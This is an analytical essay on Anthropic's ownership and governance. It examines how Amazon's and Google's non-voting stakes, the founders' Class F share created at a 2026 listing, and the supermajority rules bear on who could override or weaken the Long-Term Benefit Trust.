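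The best evidence for 2024 comes from the UK's competition regulator, which investigated whether Amazon's or Google's investment amounted to a merger. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into stock on agreed terms. Lenders ordinarily have no vote at stockholder meetings, and these notes could convert only into non-voting stock. Amazon therefore could not vote on an override when the warning appeared in May 2024, despite having invested $4 billion.

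According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google owned non-voting shares and notes that would convert into more non-voting shares. Google had no right to a board seat. The regulator removed the size of Google's stake from the published decision at the companies' request.

Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through notes between 2023 and 2025, and the notes were converting into non-voting preferred stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon had still not disclosed its percentage stake in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) cited outside estimates in the mid-to-high teens.

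*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the final prospectus gives Amazon 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Amazon has about 1.94 billion shares and Google about 1.77 billion, all non-voting Class N stock. The day before the shares began trading, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave slightly higher projections from a preliminary filing. Anthropic then sold more stock than planned. The price was also higher, so Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares in the accompanying private sale instead of 135 million.

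Amazon has converted only some of its Anthropic notes into shares, so its stake could still grow. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, against a listing price of $83. Converting the rest would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, according to Lichtenberg, but would add no votes while Amazon kept the shares.

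Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. In 2024 each had the right to consult with and advise its managers on significant business issues, although the UK's Competition and Markets Authority noted that other investors had the same or similar rights. The regulator concluded that Google did not have "material influence", the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, because the case did not meet the legal tests based on UK turnover and market share.

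Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google, and that cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A partner with that much commercial leverage could pressure Anthropic's managers, but it could not cast votes for an override.

### How non-voting stock changes the count

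*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* excluded non-voting preferred stock from the total under the combined route, so Amazon and Google could not help reach the threshold or prevent others from reaching it.

Leaving their stock out also makes each remaining share a larger fraction of the total counted. The table shows the holdings in a hypothetical company with 100 shares.

| Holder | Shares | Share of the vote if all stock votes | Share of the vote if the partners' stock is non-voting |
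|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 12 | 12% | 17.1% |
| Employees | 18 | 18% | 25.7% |
| Venture funds | 40 | 40% | 57.1% |
| Strategic partners | 30 | 30% | None |

If all 100 shares vote, an 85% rule requires 85 votes. The employees, venture funds and partners have 88 between them, so they can override the Trust even if the founders, who hold the other 12, all object. If the partners' stock is non-voting, the total falls to 70 votes and the rule requires 60. The employees and venture funds have only 58, so the founders can block the change with their 12 shares.

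Taking away the partners' votes does not always help the Trust. Suppose the founders wanted to weaken it and the partners preferred to leave it alone, perhaps because they distrusted whoever would choose the directors next. The partners could block the change by themselves if they had votes, but if their shares are nonvoting, holders of 60% of the company's shares can meet an 85% threshold without them.

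The trust agreement might not count votes the way the charter does. Morley and colleagues wrote only of "a supermajority of stockholders", which leaves unclear whether non-voting stock counts. But the anonymous report of an 85% rule refers to voting power, and a company that issues non-voting stock would have little reason to let its holders vote on something this important. Amazon and Google are therefore very likely excluded, though the charter is better evidence for this than anything Anthropic published about the trust agreement before the listing.

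Amazon and Google might each qualify to sue trustees who broke the trust agreement, even though neither could vote to change it. The lawyers describe the right to enforce the agreement in court in terms of a percentage of the company's *equity*, and both investors hold a lot of equity.

The Delaware rule that gives the Trust a separate vote on changes to its stock's rights also covers Class N, but an amendment aimed at the Trust would not ordinarily worsen Class N's rights.

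### Blocking an 85% vote

The charter required "at least" 85% of the votes, so opponents would have needed more than 15% to win.

Uncast votes had the same effect as votes against, so an override failed if the two together exceeded 15% of the total. In the example with 70 votes, employees with 11 of them could defeat an override by not voting. If holders of 10% of the votes did not vote, opponents would need only a little more than 5% to defeat it.

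Abstention was probably a minor obstacle while Anthropic was private, because its larger investors were professionals the company could contact directly. It matters more in a listed company, where many small investors never vote. Anyone seeking 85% of the outstanding votes has to persuade these investors to vote as well as to agree.

### The co-founders' share of the equity

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, or about 1.68 billion in all. He also reports that the company's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, which he describes as about 5% of Anthropic. That would put the company's total at about 16.9 billion shares, of which the co-founders own roughly 10%.

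Amazon's and Google's percentages imply a smaller total of about 13.2 billion shares, which would give the co-founders nearly 13%. The larger figure of 16.9 billion probably includes stock that Anthropic has not yet issued, such as shares for employees and for Amazon's remaining notes. That would also explain why Amazon owns 14.6% even though its notes can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it did not waive for the listing. Measured against 16.9 billion shares, its stake is about 11.5%.

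The co-founders' holding is modest. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report in August that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company. That figure is consistent with 240 million shares before the listing enlarged the total. The same story described the planned founder stock as the first voting power Anthropic's leaders would have beyond the votes of their ordinary shares.

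The co-founders' share of the Class A votes is larger than their share of the equity because some large investors hold nonvoting stock. Of the 13.2 billion shares after the listing, Amazon and Google have about 3.7 billion nonvoting shares. The other buyers in the private sale, which Anthropic lists as AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, bought nearly 0.2 billion more. That leaves at most about 9.3 billion Class A shares, and fewer if strategic partners have other Class N stock, so the co-founders have at least 18% of the Class A votes.

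If only Class A stock is counted, the seven co-founders hold enough to block an override that requires 85%, because all the other Class A holders together would reach 82% at most. Six of the seven co-founders would be enough to block it.

The position just before the listing was probably similar. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new Class A shares in the offering. Without them, there were at most about 8.2 billion votes, and the co-founders had at least 20% of these, assuming that earlier voting stock carried one vote for each Class A share it became. The co-founders could also block the charter's group route, which needed the approval of 75% of the founders' stock. By 2026, then, outside investors could not have met the charter's stockholder threshold if the co-founders had all opposed them.

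This protection depended on the co-founders wanting to keep the Trust. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Class A stock keeps its vote when it changes hands, so the recipients would control most of the votes in the co-founders' current blocking stake. The Class F share, which has carried 50.1% of the general vote since the listing, is separate from these shares. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as now letting the co-founders overrule the Trust with the employees' help, and he does not mention them needing Amazon or Google.

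### What happens when a partner sells

Anthropic says in its registration statement that strategic partners are the main holders of its non-voting Class N stock, which generally becomes voting Class A stock when sold or transferred to an unaffiliated third party. Amazon cannot vote its shares, but a pension fund that bought them could. Class A stock is not convertible, so sales by the partners increase the total number of votes, and later sales do not reduce it.

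The table estimates the effect of the largest possible sales. It uses the shares disclosed at the listing, leaves out the Class F share and assumes that the co-founders keep all their stock.

| Situation | Largest possible number of Class A votes | Votes needed to block an 85% rule | Co-founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the listing | 9.3 billion | Just over 1.4 billion | 18% |
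| Amazon sells all its shares | 11.2 billion | Just over 1.7 billion | 15% |
| Amazon and Google sell all their shares | 13.0 billion | Just over 1.95 billion | 13% |

If Amazon alone sold its shares, the co-founders' stake in Class A would be close to the minimum needed to block a vote, and the figures are too rough to show whether it would be above or below. If Google sold as well, the co-founders would need allies with about 2% of the votes.

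The buyers would not necessarily be able to carry an override. A single buyer of Amazon's entire holding would pay about $161 billion at the listing price and hold about 17% of the Class A votes. That would be enough to block an override, but to pass one the buyer would need the support of other investors with another 68%. If many funds bought the shares instead, even more investors would have to agree.

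Amazon might try to choose a buyer that shared its views. Stock transferred to a subsidiary would presumably remain non-voting, since a subsidiary is an affiliate. Stock sold to an independent fund would gain votes, but the fund would control them and have its own reasons for using them.

The partners could also buy Class A shares on the stock market, unless their agreements with Anthropic forbid it. The cap on Amazon's notes limits its ownership. According to EconoTimes, Google's purchase agreement also allowed Anthropic to sell Google fewer shares if the full amount would put it over a contractual ownership limit, with a new note covering the rest of the money. Even without such limits, either company would have to buy about 1.4 billion existing Class A shares to get a blocking stake, and several times as many to get near 85%.

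### Votes that outsiders could not trace before the listing

The public knew least about the stockholders whose votes mattered most before the listing. Venture funds and other investors held the voting preferred stock, while employees and former employees held some of the common stock. Anthropic did not publish a list of its stockholders and their votes.

The *Anthropic Report* (2024) from Notice.co, which tracks the share prices of private companies, uses public corporate filings to list the preferred stock in each funding round. Series A had about 48.6 million shares, which sold for $2.57 each, and the three parts of Series D together had about 185 million. These figures count the shares Anthropic was allowed to issue, so it may have issued fewer.

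The list helps show how little money Series A investors needed to block the charter's group route. Slightly more than half of their stock was about 24.3 million shares, for which the original buyers had paid about $62 million, compared with Amazon's $4 billion in notes. An early investor with a small stake could therefore have had far more power over the Trust than Amazon or Google.

But the list doesn't show who owns each series or what voting rights it carries, so even a fund known to have invested in Series C might have had no votes. Notice.co's figure of 760 million common shares is less useful than the list, because it appears to be the number the charter authorised. Companies normally authorise extra common shares for employees and for investors who convert their preferred shares.

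Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private company shares, says that the estate of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024. It does not say how many votes, if any, came with the shares. Under an 85% rule, an 8% voting stake would have been more than half of what was needed to block an override.

The gap in the record matters most for the period before November 2025, when the combined route required only 75%. The co-founders' 2026 share of the vote would not have been enough on its own to block that route. They may have held a larger share in 2024, before later funding rounds diluted it, but blocking the route would have taken more than 25% of the vote, and no published figure shows whether they had that much.

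## How the 2026 stock market listing changed who can override the Trust

Before the listing, the co-founders had enough votes to stop an 85% supermajority but far too few to win an ordinary vote by themselves. On 20 November 2026, immediately before the offering closed, Anthropic issued one share of a new class, Class F, to a company that the seven co-founders own. That share alone carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote.

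The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale of stock raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The banks that ran the offering then exercised an option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to nearly $120 billion by Zinner's count. At $83 a share, $81.3 billion pays for about 980 million shares, so the 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's closing announcement must include the banks' extra shares.

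### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Each has a different mix of votes and financial rights.

| Class | Main holders | Vote on general matters | Financial claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders personally and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% | None |
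| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but votes on a few specified matters | None |
| T | The Trust | None, but elects and removes most of the board | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |

Class A is the stock the public can buy. Buyers in the offering paid about $94 billion for roughly 12% of it, which gives them about 6% of the general vote. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. But their votes could matter if the co-founders disagreed among themselves, or if a proposal needed more than a simple majority, as an override probably does.

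Class A and Class F stockholders, voting together in the general vote, now also fill all three board seats that the Trust does not. Preferred investors have therefore lost their separate seat, and the co-founders can fill it.

### How the co-founders' company votes

The co-founders' company is called Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists its first members as Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish.

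The Class F share's vote count adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total, or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. If there are 9.3 billion Class A votes, the most that the ownership figures at the listing allow, the Class F share has about 9.34 billion. Issuing more Class A stock dilutes every other voter but leaves the co-founders' company with the same percentage.

The co-founders also own at least 18% of the Class A stock, which gives them another 9% of the general vote. If they vote their own shares the same way as the company's, they have about 59%. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei controls some further votes because two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him irrevocable proxies. A proxy lets one person vote another's shares, and an irrevocable one cannot ordinarily be withdrawn. The co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and similar proxies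 could let them keep some of the votes on stock they donate.

A majority of the members decides how the company votes. With all seven in place, four can direct the Class F share. That number falls as members leave, so if only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one co-founder has left and the other six split three to three on a proposal. If 60% of the Class A votes favour it and 40% oppose it, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, so the Class A holders in effect decide the matter. The co-founders would keep some influence because their personal shares still count in that split.

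A co-founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a republished Reuters story based on an early copy of the filing. The limit on selling seems loose, since Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. Someone who started with 240 million shares would then have 4.8 million left, worth about $400 million at the listing price. None of the co-founders would therefore lose membership by fulfilling the pledge to donate 80%.

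### When the Class F share ends

Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the number of co-founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. There are seven co-founders, so the 90-day period would begin if a fifth left.

Reuters described the rule slightly differently. In the story that Ya Libnan republished, a transition period begins when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If successors count, the co-founders might be able to keep the share in effect after their involvement in Anthropic ends by bringing in new members. The prospectus's cover page says the co-founders will "initially" be the only members, which would also allow others to join later.

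Lichtenberg was writing about the filed version, so his account is the better evidence. But a short news summary could easily leave out a rule on successors. That difference matters because one version ties the share to seven particular people, while the other might let them pass control to successors.

### Employees' Class E stock

Anthropic created Class E for its employees and excluded the co-founders from it. The stock has no financial value, and the company says its holders vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections".

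Rijo reports that an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the stock. This may mean that people who leave for other reasons can keep theirs. If so, the Class E voters could eventually include many former employees, who no longer depend on the co-founders for their jobs. Current employees do depend on them, and the company's managers have some influence over who votes because the company decides whom to hire.

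The number of Class E votes needed to approve or block a proposal is unconfirmed, and so is how the votes are divided among employees. One vote per person would favour recent recruits, who may soon outnumber longer-serving staff at a fast-growing company. Votes based on seniority or years of service would give more weight to those who have worked with the co-founders longer.

### The vote that can now change the Trust

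The exact vote needed to amend or end the Trust since the listing is unconfirmed, including which classes of stock take part, what percentages they need and whether the board or the trustees must also agree. These terms should be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with the founders' agreement as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, and in the charter that took effect at the listing.

Published descriptions give only an outline of who can override the Trust. On the day trading began, Stokel-Walker wrote in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, but he didn't name them. Mowshowitz writes in his summary of the registration statement that the co-founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, but he gives no percentages there.

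The earlier charter thresholds are a poor guide to the current rule. One of the two old routes required separate approval from Series A investors and from holders of other voting preferred stock. All five classes in the prospectus are common stock, so that route could not continue in its old form. The other route required 85% of the general vote. Anthropic could have kept that threshold, but it would have a different effect now that one share carries more than half of the vote.

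Mowshowitz's reading fits what is known about Class E. The co-founders' company can win an ordinary stockholder vote on its own, so any decision for which it needs the employees' votes must have a special rule. Anthropic gave employees a class of stock that votes only on limited matters, and changing the Trust is an obvious candidate.

Mowshowitz's reading would be hard to reconcile with a single count requiring approval by 85% of the general vote. The co-founders would need about 4.8 billion Class A votes from other holders, more than half of all Class A votes. Employees are very unlikely to hold that many, since venture funds, other early investors and buyers in the offering also hold Class A stock. Class E stock would not help because it has no general vote. If he is right, employees probably vote on the Trust as a separate class, and the co-founders need both their own company's approval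 and some majority of Class E.

The rule Mowshowitz describes would move the power to override the Trust from investors to co-founders and employees. In 2024, critics worried that a few large investors could undo the Trust. Under this rule, investors could not do this without the co-founders and might have no part in the decision. The co-founders and employees would act through two classes of stock with no financial value, but they would still have a financial interest in the result because the co-founders own Class A stock and many employees probably do too.

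Mowshowitz's summary leaves unclear whether anyone besides the co-founders and employees must agree. It may omit a required vote by the board or by Class A holders. Stokel-Walker's "variety of parties" could mean only two groups or more than two.

### Whether the board and the trustees must agree

Under Delaware law, a charter amendment still requires a proposal from the board, and also the Trust's consent if it would take away Class T's special rights. When all seven board seats are filled, the three directors elected in the general vote can propose an amendment only if at least one of the Trust's four directors joins them.

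The law does not require a board vote to amend the trust agreement, although Anthropic may have added such a requirement before the listing. If the current rule required the trustees' consent, the co-founders and employees could not overrule them, and Mowshowitz's reading would be wrong.

The new charter could also contain its own override, because a company's charter can set a condition under which a class of stock ends or loses its votes. Meeting that condition later does not amend the charter, so it would not trigger the consent that Delaware law requires for an amendment. For instance, the charter could provide that Class T loses its right to elect directors if Class F and a supermajority of Class E vote for it. The Trust would have been able to object when Anthropic adopted the charter, but not when the vote took place.

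No published account confirms such a condition, and loops found no stockholder override in the September charter, but that charter predates Class F and Class E. Such a condition would explain why the filing covers the possible disappearance of Class T stock, and would also fit Mowshowitz's reading. It was reasonable to conclude from the September charter that any override must be in the trust agreement, but that conclusion may not hold for the charter that replaced it.

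### A hypothetical 85% rule

Suppose that holders of 85% of the general vote can override the trustees, and that Class F votes are included in a single count. The size of the Class F share could then affect whether an override succeeds.

No override could then pass without the co-founders' company. If every Class A holder voted for an override and the company voted against it, supporters would have 49.9% of the vote, short of the 85% required. To reach 85% itself, the company would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

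The co-founders' personal shares would supply some of these votes. The table shows what they would need under three possible thresholds, assuming all seven vote their own stock in favour and there are 9.3 billion Class A votes.

| Share of the general vote required | Share of all Class A votes needed | Share needed from the other Class A holders |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% | 18% |
| 75% | 50% | 39% |
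| 85% | 70% | 63% |

At a two-thirds threshold, the co-founders would need fewer than one in five of the votes that other people hold. At 85%, they would need nearly two-thirds of those votes, which would require broad support from large investors. The old percentage alone does not show how much depends on whether Class F counts.

Opponents of an override would also need more stock than before. When only ordinary shares voted, holders of slightly more than 15% of them could block an override, which needed 85%. Now that Class F votes count too, opponents need just over 30% of Class A, or about 2.8 billion shares, worth roughly $232 billion at the listing price. The buyers in the offering could not block an override even if they all voted together.

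If the rule counted all outstanding votes and the holders of 20% of Class A did not vote, opponents would need only a little more than 10%. The co-founders' company would not have a turnout problem, because a few people can decide at a single meeting how to cast its half of the vote.

If Class F votes were left out of the count, the co-founders could still block an override with their 18% of Class A, but to pass one they would need about 82% of the other holders' votes. The 85% route in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* left out Class T votes, and the drafters of the new documents could have excluded Class F in the same way. If they kept the old formula, which counted all other stock with a general vote, Class F would be included.

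### What changes once the Class F share is gone

When the Class F share ends, Class A will hold the whole general vote. KSL reports that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Companies have used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election can replace only about a third of the directors.

The change would limit new investors' power over the three seats filled by the general vote. If each group contained one of those seats, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board early only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. The Trust would still choose the other four directors, but its power to remove them at will might depend on an exception in the charter.

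Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough co-founders leave. It would elect most of the board, and no single stockholder would control the remaining seats. He doubts it would use this power mainly for AI safety, because he sees it as a good-governance body rather than a safety body.

The Trust's security would then depend on what happened to the override. If it became a single 85% count, any group with slightly more than 15% of Class A could block a change. A listed company with many small investors might never reach 85%, so the trustees would probably be safer than while the co-founders held Class F.

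If the rule required approval from both Class F and Class E, nobody could give Class F's approval once that class no longer existed. The documents might then let Class A holders take its place, which would bring investors back into the process. They might instead leave the decision to the employees, or let the override lapse, so that the Trust could be changed only with the trustees' consent. Which of these applies is unconfirmed. It could matter for a long time, because the Trust's share, unlike the co-founders', has no expiry date.

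### If the Trust loses its Class T stock

According to KSL, Anthropic's filing covers the possibility that the Class T stock disappears and the possibility that it passes to someone not bound by the company's mission. A new holder of the Class T share would presumably take over the right to elect four of the seven directors. If the share disappeared, someone else would have to fill those seats. The replacement rule is unconfirmed, but the simplest one would be to add the seats to the general vote. Under that rule, the co-founders' company could elect the entire board while the Class F share existed, and Class A holders could do so after it ended.

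The public benefit purpose would still bind the directors, but it is a weaker protection than the Trust because only stockholders can sue to enforce it. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute normally requires those stockholders to own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, the requirement is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of stock. At the listing price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so far more investors can now bring such a case than when Anthropic was private.

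Winning would be difficult, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over the balance. They meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board could therefore put much more weight on profit without breaking the law.

Anthropic's public benefit purpose can also change. Under Delaware law, a company can stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter, which requires a board proposal and a majority of the stockholder vote. If the co-founders' company elected the whole board and still held 50.1% of the vote, it could control both steps. Preventing that would require a higher threshold in Anthropic's charter or a Class E vote on the company's purpose.

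## The argument that the override makes the Trust revocable

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024) argues that if other people can rewrite the Trust, the trustees may be able to check those people only as long as they tolerate it. Anthropic has disclosed a good deal since then, and some parts of his argument have held up better than others.

### Stein-Perlman's case in 2024

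The argument has five parts:

1. Enough stockholders can change the Trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent.
2. Anthropic had not disclosed how many votes this would take.
3. A few large investors, interested mainly in profit, might hold that many.
4. Trustees who knew this might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked, even if nobody ever held a vote.
5. A company with a strong trust would have good reason to publish its terms, and Anthropic had not published them.

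The claim about the trustees' fear matters most. If it is right, the Trust could keep its board seats for years while stockholders in effect decided how it could use them.

Stein-Perlman said only that the public information was consistent with the Trust being powerless. He was open to some limits on the trustees' power, since somebody might need to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, or investors might want the reassurance. He objected to the secrecy, and asked Anthropic to publish the rules for changing the Trust, promise to announce any changes, and explain what the Trust was doing at the time.

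Cullen, commenting on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought even "maybe powerless" was too strong. Cullen would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for example with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5%. Cullen compared the Trust to the US president, who still has power even though Congress can override a veto. Another commenter, Larks, replied that a president's veto is effectively worthless when the other party has a disciplined supermajority. On that view, the size of the threshold matters less than how united the stockholders are.

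### What later disclosures changed

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained later in 2024 set thresholds of 75% and, from November 2025, 85%, but only for changes to the charter itself. He wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that all his concerns still stood in some form, though he counted it slightly in Anthropic's favour that he had found nothing alarming. He expected most of the stockholders' remaining power to come from the trust agreement, especially their right to enforce it.

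He worried less about enforcement after an outsider told him that it mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He called this good news, but he had not verified it and remained somewhat suspicious. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any big concerns.

The agreement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 largely supports what the outsider told him. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside investors can enforce the agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The calculation excludes the co-founders' Class F share. If it counts only Class A stock, 10% is up to 930 million shares, worth about $77 billion at the listing price. Amazon and Google cannot qualify with non-voting shares,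 although the lawyers' 2023 description had left that possible because it referred to equity.

Stein-Perlman soon stopped suspecting Amazon and Google. Once he knew that neither company owned voting shares, he asked who did and how that might change.

Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), call the override a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. In May 2026 they noted that the co-founders' stock could make the override hard or even impossible for other investors to use. They presumed that a stock market listing would dilute the co-founders and weaken this obstacle. Instead, the listing left the co-founders with the Class F share.

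Fried and Reiter also found a clause in the 2026 charter that makes it harder to weaken the Trust by enlarging the board. The company could change the number of directors without the Trust's consent only if it was adding seats and the Trust elected at least half of the new directors. The Trust had four of the seven seats, so it would have kept its majority however many seats the company added. Adding four seats, for example, would have given it at least six of eleven.

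These disclosures do not refute the first part of Stein-Perlman's argument, but they greatly weaken the suggestion that a few outside investors could override the trustees. They do not show whether the possibility of an override affects what the trustees do.

### How an unused threat could restrain the trustees

Suppose the trustees are considering electing directors who would hold back a profitable AI model, which would reduce the company's value by some percentage. Each stockholder has a limit, the largest loss they would accept before voting for an override. The limits differ because some stockholders care more about safety, and some worry that an override might cause bad publicity or resignations.

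If all the votes are ranked by these limits, from lowest to highest, the override passes only if the stockholder at the 85% mark prefers it. Everyone ranked earlier has a lower limit and will already support it, so the limit at the 85% mark is the largest loss the trustees can impose without losing their power.

The table shows that loss, as a share of the company's value, for three hypothetical groups of stockholders.

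| Stockholders | 50% rule | 75% rule | 85% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits range evenly from 0% to 40% | 20% | 30% | 34% |
| One investor has 60% of the votes and a limit of 5%; the others' limits range evenly from 0% to 40% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Everyone's limit is between 8% and 12% | 10% | 11% | 11.4% |

In the first group, a 20% loss turns half the votes against the trustees, and it takes a 34% loss to turn 85% against them. The higher threshold gives the trustees much more freedom because the stockholders disagree with one another.

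The large investor in the second group reduces that freedom at every threshold. Once 60% of the votes favour an override, an 85% rule requires only another 25%. But a large holding can also protect the trustees. If the same investor had a limit of 35%, no smaller loss could lead to an override under any of the three rules.

In the third group, the stockholders have nearly the same interest, so the threshold hardly matters. Raising it from 50% to 85% lets the trustees impose an extra loss of only 1.4% of the company's value. Larks described this situation, in which a supermajority rule offers little protection against people who all want the same thing.

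Real trustees would not know anyone's exact limit, so they would probably stop well short of it. Suppose they value the Trust's future influence ten times as much as the current decision, and would lose both in an override. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of an override is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the decision matters as much as all of the Trust's future influence, they could accept a chance of up to 50%. The threat would therefore discourage trustees more from ordinary disagreements with stockholders than from taking a stand on something they thought vital.

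Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether fear of the override was restraining the trustees, because trustees who never upset stockholders may simply agree with them. Fried and Reiter assume that this fear will deter directors from going too far. They are less sure that it explains why Anthropic has so far avoided a public crisis, since the company is young and the credit may belong to the particular people in charge.

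### Why stockholders might not use the override

Fried and Reiter doubt that a supermajority would strongly oppose the trustees when humanity was actually at risk. Even investors who did oppose them might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Fried and Reiter think an override is most likely when the Trust's directors seem unreasonable and few outsiders would object to removing them.

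This is reassuring only if investors recognise the danger. In the model, stockholders who believe an AI system is dangerous will accept a larger loss to stop it. But if nearly everyone sees the danger, a board chosen by investors might stop the system too. The Trust is most useful when the trustees have noticed a risk that most investors doubt, and those investors may well think the trustees unreasonable.

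The trustees can also act before anyone organises a vote. They can replace one of their directors themselves, and the board can postpone a release at a single meeting, while a campaign for 85% of the votes in a listed company would usually take weeks. A two-month delay might be over before an override could pass. A decision to withhold a model permanently is harder to protect this way, because new directors could reverse it. The trustees would also have less of an advantage against co-founders and employees, who work at the same company and could organise much faster.

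One of the Trust's powers, refusing to approve certain risk reports, does not depend on directors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses and manages the risks of its models. Sharma explains that the company sometimes justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its systems add little to the risks other developers already create. In those cases, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report.

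The policy is less secure than the charter. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Fried and Reiter cite, Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had paused work on a model that it might classify as dangerous, but it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

### What Anthropic's silence showed

Stein-Perlman could hardly imagine why Anthropic would keep the trust agreement private unless its terms were weak and would make the company look bad. The strength of that inference depends on how often a company with strong terms would also keep them private.

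Suppose a reader initially thinks weak and strong terms are equally likely, and expects a company with weak terms to stay silent 90% of the time. If a company with strong terms would stay silent only 20% of the time, silence raises the chance of weak terms from 50% to 82%. If a company with strong terms would stay silent 60% of the time, silence raises that chance only to 60%.

In the replies to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zachary Brown suggested that Anthropic might have kept quiet about the Trust's terms even if they were strong. Publishing the details of a powerful trust could have made the company look vulnerable to the kind of turmoil OpenAI had gone through six months earlier, when its board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days.

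Stein-Perlman answered that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence. He quoted Dario Amodei describing investors who worried that "this body of random people" could take the company in a direction contrary to shareholder value. Brown also expected the major investors to know the terms already. This weakens Brown's explanation somewhat, since they would have learned nothing new from publication, but publication might still have worried staff, customers or future investors.

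Another commenter, Habryka, offered a more mundane explanation for Anthropic's silence about the Trust. He had often asked Anthropic employees to clarify the company's commitments, and they told him they could not and referred him to its official publications. If the company treated all such questions this way, its silence was not strong evidence that the agreement contained anything embarrassing.

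The 2026 filing cannot fully establish which terms Anthropic had left undisclosed in 2024. The filed agreement mentions the Class F share, which did not exist then, so the company must have revised the text. Its enforcement terms are demanding, and the charter thresholds were high by ordinary corporate standards. Both are evidence against the suspicion that the undisclosed terms were weak, but an earlier version could have been weaker than the one filed.

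The filing also does not show that Anthropic would have published the agreement by choice, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the arrangements that matter to investors. loops had guessed that the listing would make the agreement public, but thought Anthropic should publish it sooner because the public has an interest in who controls powerful AI.

### Giving small holders more votes

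Ebenezer Dukakis proposed the square-root rule in the replies to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* so that an override would need agreement from many independent people. The rule would give employees and former employees more influence, and Dukakis hoped investors would trust them because they also owned stock. Dukakis also suggested using the logarithm of each holding instead, which would favour small holders even more.

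In a hypothetical company, two investors hold 30 million shares each and 400 employees hold 100,000 shares each. The table compares the three ways of counting.

| Votes based on | Two investors together | 400 employees together |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 60% | 40% |
| Square root of each holding | 8% | 92% |
| Logarithm of each holding | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The investors could no longer override the trustees, but under an 85% rule the employees could do it alone. That would protect the Trust only if employees care more about its purpose than investors do.

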